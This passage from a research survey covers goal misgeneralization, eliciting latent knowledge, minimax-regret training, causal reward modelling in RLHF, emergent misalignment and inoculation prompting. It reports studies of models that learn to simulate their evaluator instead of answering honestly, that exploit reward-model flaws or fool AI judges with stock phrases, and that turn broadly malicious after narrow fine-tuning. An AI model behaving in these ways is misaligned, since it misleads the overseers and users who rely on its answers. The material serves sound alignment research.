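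Developers cannot vary everything that might matter during training. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. A scheduling assistant trained before 2020 might have learned to book meetings at restaurants rather than wherever its user prefers, and nothing in its training would have revealed the difference.

### The formal account

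Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams and, like Richens and Everitt, treat an agent as something that produces a policy for every distribution it may face. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal in each of them. Let U be the utility that training rewards, S the set of training distributions, and Ũ some other utility. They define two terms:

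- Goal-environment ambiguity: in every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for U and for Ũ.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent is robustly capable on S by the measure of U, but on new distributions it is robustly capable only by the measure of some other utility and does very badly by the measure of U.

Taken literally, their definition of goal misgeneralization is too broad. If a utility function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is optimal, so even an agent that gets stuck would count. Shah and colleagues avoid this by requiring the unintended goal to be a non-trivial task.

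The central result, Lemma 1, has three premises:

1. Training may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S by the measure of U.
2. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ.
3. In some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very bad for U.

Training may therefore produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every possible distribution is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may produce it. But in the distribution where the two utilities diverge, this agent does very badly as measured by U. This proof does not assume that a network contains an explicit goal or plans.

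The argument is valid, so its importance depends on how often the premises hold. Divergence is the easiest premise to accept, because many features stay fixed in training. Exact ambiguity is more demanding. It holds in CoinRun when the coin is always at the end of the level and the agent can earn reward no other way. It fails if even a few coins are elsewhere, because an agent that always goes right then misses some of them and is no longer optimal.

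Goal misgeneralization can also occur without exact ambiguity. Agents in the cheese maze kept heading for the corner after this had stopped being the best policy, and the agent that collected too many shields had received rewards only for apples. Real training usually stops short of the best possible policy, so a proxy that works nearly all the time can persist. The lemma describes one way the failure can arise, and removing the ambiguity may not prevent it.

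### Learning what the evaluator would say

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report beliefs that its trainers cannot check. In their example, a human engineer labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from those labels, all of which are right. The model may have learned to report whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies get a perfect score in training, but they give opposite answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

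*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond. People watch the diamond through a camera, and a thief might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system can predict what the camera will show, so it presumably represents the tampering somewhere. The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. They hope for a "direct translator", which puts the system's knowledge into human terms, but they may get a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

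Honesty here means giving the answer that the system considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of Richens and Everitt's theorem, a capable enough agent whose observations settle the question will believe the truth. For such an agent, honest answers and true answers are the same, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. However, developers can reward only what the evaluator believes to be true.

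By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose that the model recognizes a certain kind of bug every time, but the engineer misses it in 70% of cases. Answering "correct" then matches the engineer's label 70% of the time and answering "buggy" matches it 30% of the time, so the most capable model gives the false answer. If the engineer missed only 30% of these bugs, and did so unpredictably, the honest answer would match the label more often. The proof establishes dishonesty on the questions the evaluator gets wrong. An agent that is capable only on the training distributions could copy those mistakes and still be honest about everything else.

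Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation. Training then gives the same reward for telling the truth and for agreeing with the evaluator. If training is also indifferent between agents that are equally capable on the training distributions, then by Lemma 1 it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The two theorems describe different kinds of failure under the distinction that Shah and colleagues draw. The reward is misspecified when the evaluator's training labels are wrong, while goal misgeneralization occurs when the labels are all correct but fit more than one goal. The difference is small here, because training rewards agreement with the evaluator in both cases. As Christiano and colleagues remark, the human simulator is in a sense the correct model of how the labels were produced.

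Christiano and colleagues had already made both arguments informally. They noted that training would favour the human simulator if people made mistakes, and that the two reporters would score equally well if people made none. The 2026 paper adds exact definitions and makes the assumption of indifference explicit. For simplicity, it also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues considered a mismatch in variables a central difficulty.

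### Is training really indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. This definition does not assign a probability to either outcome. The theorem would still hold if one training run in a million produced an evaluation simulator and nobody could tell in advance which. The theorem rules out certainty, which developers do not have about most properties of their systems.

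The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for every strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour. But agents that earn the same reward may not be equally easy for training to find, because that also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a strategy whose bias was known to exclude simulators, because that strategy would not be indifferent. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper by early December 2026, but this objection follows from Shah and colleagues' 2022 point that when training data fit two goals, both are possible, but inductive bias will typically make one much more likely.

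Experiments support the view that training favours some goals over others. If it didn't, repeated runs should produce a mixture of goals, but Langosco and colleagues got the same proxy from different random starting points. Brown and Young found that their agents' preferences depended more on an object's shape than its colour, and that preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted through the second. They could also predict much of an agent's later behaviour from its training history.

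But inductive bias is hard to predict across systems. The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line preferred colour to shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young found. The two experiments used different games, networks and objects, and any of these might explain the difference.

Counting goals is not enough to support the related argument that training will probably find an unintended goal because far more unintended goals than intended ones fit the training data. Training can strongly favour a small group of solutions. It regularly finds networks that generalize well, even though far more networks memorize their training examples and fail on new ones. But this does not show that training favours the goals developers want.

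Training's bias probably sometimes favours the wrong solutions. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal or that provide reward more often. For example, collecting keys is easier than opening chests. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring about food and love. For ELK, the bias could favour either the intended solution or the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating what the system already knows is the most natural way to answer. But if the system represents the world very differently from how people do, translating may be harder than simulating a person.

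Developers could also try to break the tie by examining a system's internal computation as well as its answers. In early 2022, a prize contest for solutions to ELK attracted 197 proposals, many of them along these lines. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main groups of proposals and a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change with the system's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two situations look the same on camera. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Another idea was to penalize a reporter for using too much of the system's internal state, but this fails if predicting what a person will believe takes less information than working out what is true.

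One conceivable case of failure was enough to defeat a proposal in the contest, so the counterexamples show that these methods offer no guarantee, but not that they would usually fail. Theorem 5.2 does not settle whether the methods work either, because a strategy that selects agents by their internal computation may prefer one of two agents that behave alike. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback in training. Shah and colleagues also favour such tools, but warn that training against them could produce a model whose deception the tools also fail to detect.

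## Preventing and predicting goal misgeneralization

Developers can make goal misgeneralization less likely by training an agent more often in situations where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. But such situations may be rare, and developers may not know which proxy goal to worry about. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training methods in which a second program searches for these situations. It proves that an ideal version would prevent goal misgeneralization, and existing versions helped in most of its experiments.

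They call each possible situation a level, as in a video game. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze and the cheese is usually in the top left corner, which makes "go to the corner" a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if at least one of the best policies for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible return, which is the total reward under the true goal, with later rewards counting for less. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment.

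Theorem 1 is about ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorem assumes only that training gets within a small ε of the best average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

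For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99%, so even if it scores 0 where the best policy would score 1, its average return is only 0.01 below the best. But if the cheese is away from the corner in every deployment level, the same mouse can fail in almost all of them.

Theorem 2 is about minimax regret training, in which an adversary, here a program that selects levels, looks for the ones where the agent's regret is highest. The agent then trains on those levels. The aim is to find the policy whose worst-case regret is lowest:

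Choose the policy π that minimizes the maximum, over all mixes of levels Λ, of the expected regret of π on Λ

If the mouse always goes to the corner, it has no regret in levels where the cheese is there. The adversary therefore selects only the other levels, and it can do this without being told what the proxy goal is. The average loss then rises from 0.01 to nearly 1, and the mouse can reduce it only by going to the cheese.

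According to Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also be within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The agent observes the whole level, so a single policy could act perfectly in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

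The theorem guarantees nearly perfect performance everywhere, so it rules out incompetence as well as wrong goals. This is a demanding standard for a training method, and the theorem does not provide a way to meet it.

It also matters that the adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing the agent's score. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize the score in the cheese maze, usually about 80% of the levels it stored were impossible to solve, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The agent learns nothing from such levels. No policy could do better on them, so their regret is zero and an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

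The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5, so the adversary may keep selecting levels with these doors even if the mouse has a regret of 0.4 in another level where it could improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that learning stagnates in such cases, and developed a version of the method in which the agent keeps learning.

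### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three 13 × 13 grid games that they adapted from earlier work on goal misgeneralization. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
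| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained in the ordinary way performed well in familiar levels but pursued the proxy goal in levels that distinguished it from the intended one. These thresholds are not universal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels had been enough.

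The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could vary a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

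Both methods estimate regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would do in a given level. The practical estimate uses the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also wrote programs that calculate the best possible score exactly.

In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed ten times that share. ACCEL with exact scores generalized well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even 0.001%. The adversaries usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than chance would, as the theory predicts.

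But with the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in this game have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom scores highly there by luck. Its best score so far therefore underestimates the best possible score, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary chooses these levels too rarely. Calculating the best possible score exactly meant checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which suggests how hard exact calculation would be for realistic tasks.

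In a test of 122 cheese positions in one maze, some agents that did well overall still failed at particular positions.

Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training, but running ordinary training for longer was not a good substitute. In the game with the dish, longer ordinary training eventually solved the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still gave worse results than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

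Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training may find the proxy goal. In the same game, whether it did so depended heavily on inductive bias. The researchers had deliberately made the dish more prominent than the cheese by showing it to the network in six layers of the image instead of one. When they showed it in only one, even ordinary training was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels.

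### Why the guarantee and the impossibility lemma are both true

Theorem 2 is consistent with the impossibility lemma of Friedl and colleagues, which gives conditions under which training may always produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The lemma applies only if the true goal and the proxy goal have the same best policies in every training situation. Theorem 2 assumes that the adversary can select any level that might occur in deployment, and that the agent receives the correct reward there. If the two goals have different best policies in even one of those levels, the lemma does not apply.

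The maze experiments illustrate both cases. When no training level was distinguishing and edits could not create one, the adversary had no distinguishing level to select, so regret-based training also failed. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese, it prevented goal misgeneralization even though none of the original training levels was distinguishing. Theorem 1, unlike the lemma, covers the case where distinguishing levels exist but are very rare.

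Developers therefore need to know whether they can generate the situations that matter and reward behaviour in them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned world models could generate a wide range of situations. They also expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries. However, if an agent can tell a simulated emergency from a real one, the two are different levels, and good behaviour in the simulation doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a real emergency.

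Correct rewards may be harder to provide. In the example of the engineer who labels code, an adversary might well generate code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer would label this code correct, so a model that agreed would have no regret, and minimax regret training would not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in those situations.

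### Keeping several goals open

Developers could have a system learn several goals that fit its training data and choose between them later, instead of trying to train the right goal from the start. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method of this kind for classifiers. In the paper's example, all the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. Invariant risk minimization could not help here, because the background matches the label in every picture.

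Their network has several output units, called heads, which must all label the training pictures correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand. Training makes the heads' answers on these pictures as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because one head could use the same feature as another and reverse its answers. Someone then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that got the most of these right is kept.

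In tests where a spurious feature matched the label perfectly in training, this method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. It still needs unlabelled examples on which the possible rules disagree, a head that has learned the correct rule, and a person who can label those examples correctly.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* applied a similar idea, concept extrapolation, to the game CoinRun. The agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, without receiving any reward. A program then proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent trained further on the chosen reward function.

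| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that pursues the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Agent with the reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The last agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not do. This is good evidence that its goal had changed, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The program is proprietary, and the paper tests it in only one game.

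A third option is for an agent to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and can ask an expert for the best action, with a penalty for asking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest considering this approach when developers cannot generate any distinguishing situations before deployment. Asking for help does not conflict with the lemma, because the expert supplies information that was missing from training. But the agent has to recognize that it needs help, which may be hard in CoinRun because the coin, walls and enemies all look familiar and only their arrangement has changed.

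### Predicting goals from training history

If developers cannot rule out unintended goals, they may still be able to predict which ones an agent will learn. Brown and Young fitted object scores to their maze agents' choices, and the scores correctly predicted 89.7% of held-out pairs. But using such scores requires first observing an agent in the new situations, and developers would rather know its preferences before then.

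Brown and Young therefore also tried to predict preferences from training history alone. They used 298 agents, each trained in one or two stages with a single goal object per stage. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The 276 test pairs included colours and shapes that had never been goals.

Their predictive model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal object raises its value to a fixed target. For example, suppose the target is 2, all features start at 0, and training divides each increase equally between colour and shape. An agent first trained on a red diamond will value red at 1 and the diamond shape at 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on red crosses adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to the cross shape.

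| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This simple rule reproduces three effects seen in the trained agents. First, agents kept their values from the first stage, so an agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Second, a feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable. Third, the shared feature's value reduced the need to learn the new feature, so an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses.

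The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. To test it, the researchers fitted these parameters on three quarters of the training histories and predicted the behaviour of agents with the remaining histories. The error in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

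| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training goal only | 0.207 |
| All training goals, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| Full model | 0.153 |

Training history therefore helps predict an agent's behaviour, and the last goal alone is a poor predictor. Including the order of the training stages improved predictions very little overall, although order mattered for some agents whose two goals shared a feature. When fitted to all the data, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 88% of clear cases. This falls to 79% if we count only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of only 0.092, so the agents had some consistent preferences that the model did not predict.

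### From mazes to large models

Mazes are useful because researchers know the true goal, can generate thousands of distinguishing levels and can sometimes calculate regret exactly. Researchers can therefore use them to show that a mechanism is possible and to learn why a remedy fails. For example, the failure in the game with keys and chests exposed a weakness in regret estimation that would probably be worse in complex tasks.

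These numbers are unlikely to hold in other settings. The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed differed tenfold between similar mazes, and it changed when the researchers displayed the dish differently. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape over colour to the type of network they used. They tested one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent once.

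Large language models also differ from these agents in ways that matter for prediction. The maze agents started from random weights, and ten colours and shapes were enough to describe every object they might pursue. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it to pursue goals, and nobody has a comparable list of features for the goals it might learn. Those goals may not be sums of simple features.

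Early goals can persist, so it is still worth checking whether later safety training replaces what a model learned earlier or only adds to it. Developers could not train hundreds of frontier models to fit a predictive rule, so they would have to fit it to cheaper training runs and see whether it held for more complex ones. Brown and Young tried this on a small scale by fitting their predictive model only to agents trained in one stage. For agents trained in two stages, its average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning equal chances to every outcome.

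## How language models generalize from fine-tuning and human feedback

A language model has already learned from much of the public web before developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Few topics are new to it, so "out of distribution" usually means different from the fine-tuning data. If developers fine-tune a model only on code, a medical question is out of distribution, even though the model was trained on plenty of medical text earlier. The model can answer the question, but nobody knows in advance which of the many kinds of answer it could give became more likely after fine-tuning.

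Methods that look for invariant relations need labelled data from several environments, but text is rarely divided that way. Ordinary reasoning datasets contain no groups of problems with the same logical structure, so Cheng et al. (2026) had to construct them for *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. To construct an environment, researchers must decide beforehand which differences should not matter.

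Models trained on human feedback face further shifts. Training moves a model's answers away from the ones people judged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to covariate shift, since the new model may use styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in the original comparisons. The people can change too, for example if experts give the feedback and beginners use the product. Developers can address both problems by collecting more feedback. That may not help when the model moves from tasks people can check, such as arithmetic, to tasks they cannot, because the new labels may all be wrong in the same direction.

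### Reward models as classifiers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, people should prefer that answer about 73% of the time. The model therefore classifies pairs of answers, and it can rely on spurious features as the pneumonia networks did. If better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, it may reward length itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model will remove such correlations.

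Flattery is a harder case than length, because it can really cause people's choices. As with raters who prefer confident answers, a method that keeps stable or causal relations would keep this one. (Bengio's Scientist AI proposal responds partly to this pull towards approval.)

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can hide these problems, because reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward models on maths problems. On unfamiliar datasets, InfoRM ranked pairs about as accurately as a standard reward model (82.5% against 83.0%). But RLHF with InfoRM cut the share of problems that a language model solved in those datasets from 80.0% to 49.9%, while RLHF with the standard reward model raised it to 83.1%.

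### Who asks and who judges

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as a medical trial would treat a drug, and the person's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would choose if they saw different texts. Ordinary preference data can reveal this under three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever they saw those texts.
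- No confounding: nothing unrecorded influences both which texts people see and what they prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of appearing.

No dataset comes close to covering every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that preferences depend on a smaller set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, and require only that every combination of features can occur. But the reward model must learn those features from raw text, which is the unsolved problem of causal representation learning.

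Confounding arises because people usually judge answers to their own questions. In the paper's example, medical experts ask more technical questions and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose that 90% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer, and that experts make up 10% of users but ask 80% of the medical questions. Users would then prefer the technical answer in 78% of the recorded comparisons. If developers showed the same questions to a random sample of users, 36% would prefer it.

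Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested how well a reward model generalizes when two features are correlated in its training data. They created artificial preferences that depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. When the two were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was right on 64.5% of test pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. At a correlation of 0.9, accuracy on these pairs fell to 57.8%, while accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs fell by less than two points. The dataset they started from had a correlation of 0.63, so ordinary data already have this weakness.

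The second experiment used judges with different aims. Some judged helpfulness and mostly saw ordinary requests, while others judged harmlessness and mostly saw attempts to provoke harmful answers. The test used synthetic labels for mismatched pairs, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. One reward model had an adversarial component, a standard tool in OOD research. This component was a second network trained to predict the judge's aim from the reward model's features, and training removed the information that made the prediction possible.

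| Training prompts that matched the judge's aim | Basic model, mismatched test | Adversarial model, mismatched test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 50% (random) | 60.0% | 63.7% |

The adversarial component helped only when training included some mismatched prompts. Causal theory is useful here because it predicts which datasets will be inadequate and recommends random assignment as a remedy. However, the experimenters gave every model each judge's objective, which a company would usually have to guess. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that redesigning the model has inherent limits. They recommend asking people for their reasons and showing them answers that differ in only one feature.

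### Reward models built on causal ideas

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a method for training reward models called Crome. A language model lists qualities that ought to matter in an answer, such as accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of those qualities. Crome also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. This trains the reward model to ignore style when neither answer is relevant.

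On RewardBench, a standard test, a reward model with 9 billion parameters scored 87.8% with Crome. The ordinary version scored 81.2%, and an earlier method that also added artificial training pairs scored 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety, reasoning and difficult chat questions, and none came from ordinary chat. Crome uses a causal method, since its rewrites are approximate interventions. But its supporting theorem assumes that each rewrite changes only one quality, and a language model's rewrites may change others too.

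Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a method that splits a reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts. Only the "causal" part determines the reward, and training removes from the other part anything that predicts people's choices. The method relies less on causality than its name suggests. On unfamiliar datasets, CausalRM ranked 85.6% of maths pairs correctly, against 83.0% for the best alternative, and 62.3% of dialogue pairs, against 60.7%.

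Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for a standard reward model. But the method doesn't compare environments, and nothing in its objective separates causes from other good predictors. The planted words meet its criterion for the "causal" part because they predict the label. A simpler explanation for the small drop is that CausalRM limits how much information this part can hold. InfoRM, which has a similar limit without the split, lost only 4.0 points.

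Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply an OOD method much more directly. Their environments are different wordings of the same underlying request. A program can check the answers to some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, while open-ended versions need an AI judge that the model may learn to fool. They first tried risk extrapolation, but a model can reduce its penalty for unequal errors by getting worse at the checkable questions. The new method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), removes this option:

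Penalty = sum over open-ended versions of (error on that version − error on the checkable versions)²

Training treats the second error as a fixed number, so only changes on the open-ended versions can reduce the penalty. The table shows the share of unfamiliar requests for which a model got every version right. The first three rows are for the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Safety | Moral reasoning | Maths |
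|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| With risk extrapolation | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| With AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without this training | 26.5% | 25.0% | 88.5% |

The original OOD method worsened performance on safety and moral reasoning, while the adapted one improved it greatly. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave full marks to any open-ended answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained the ordinary way learned to use the phrase without behaving safely, while the model trained with AIR still behaved safely according to a stricter judge. This is encouraging for generalization from checkable to uncheckable tasks, but every request in the experiments had a checkable version. AIR depends on having such a version, so it doesn't apply to questions that nobody can check in any form.

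### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts requested the same insecure code for a security course.

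As in CoinRun, the training data fit more than one lesson. Both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" account for the examples, and fine-tuning partly taught the broader lesson. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from harmless data, using answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a 3,202-item test covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They applied it to eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, left out items on the same subject as the training data, and compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Control models trained on good answers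 to the same prompts showed almost no effect, which is good evidence that the phenomenon is real.

The misalignment can still be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. With lengths equalized, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models back and forth between misaligned and good behavior.

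Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous persona that the model had already learned, the model may infer bad intent from the data, or the training process may favour broad changes over narrow ones. For the third, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that the broad solution has a lower loss on the data and is more stable. The experiments supporting these explanations use different models and data, so Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unknown. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes persona-based explanations for relying on subjectively defined directions inside the model.

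The model's earlier training matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Similarly, the early preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents persisted through later training.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning misaligns a model through a persona, removing that persona during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, he ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. He then removed these directions from the activations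 throughout fine-tuning.

Removing the directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These are causal experiments in the strict sense, because Nadaf intervened on part of the network and used random directions as a control. They draw little on causal representation learning, because he chose the concept himself and did not need sparse autoencoder features, which can differ between runs.

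However, the same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, whereas developers usually want a model to learn the skill without the side effects. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the misalignment. Nadaf's results also come from a single model, in which the original contrast between insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose did not reappear. The insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

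### Naming the unwanted behaviour in the prompt

Tan and colleagues use a simpler technique, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the behaviour that developers do not want the model to learn. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model trained with the instruction added to the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

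Fine-tuning with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, including insecure code. Unlike Nadaf's models, the models trained this way still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This would also explain why asking for insecure code for a security course mostly prevented emergent misalignment.

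In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on a classic problem from OOD research. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the others 0 to 2, and the test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature.

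Inoculation prompting shares its problem and some of its tests with OOD research, but its method is different and doesn't need a second environment. In the Spanish experiment, Spanish and capital letters always occurred together, so comparing environments could not have separated them. The instruction separates them by naming one, so developers must already know which trait to name.

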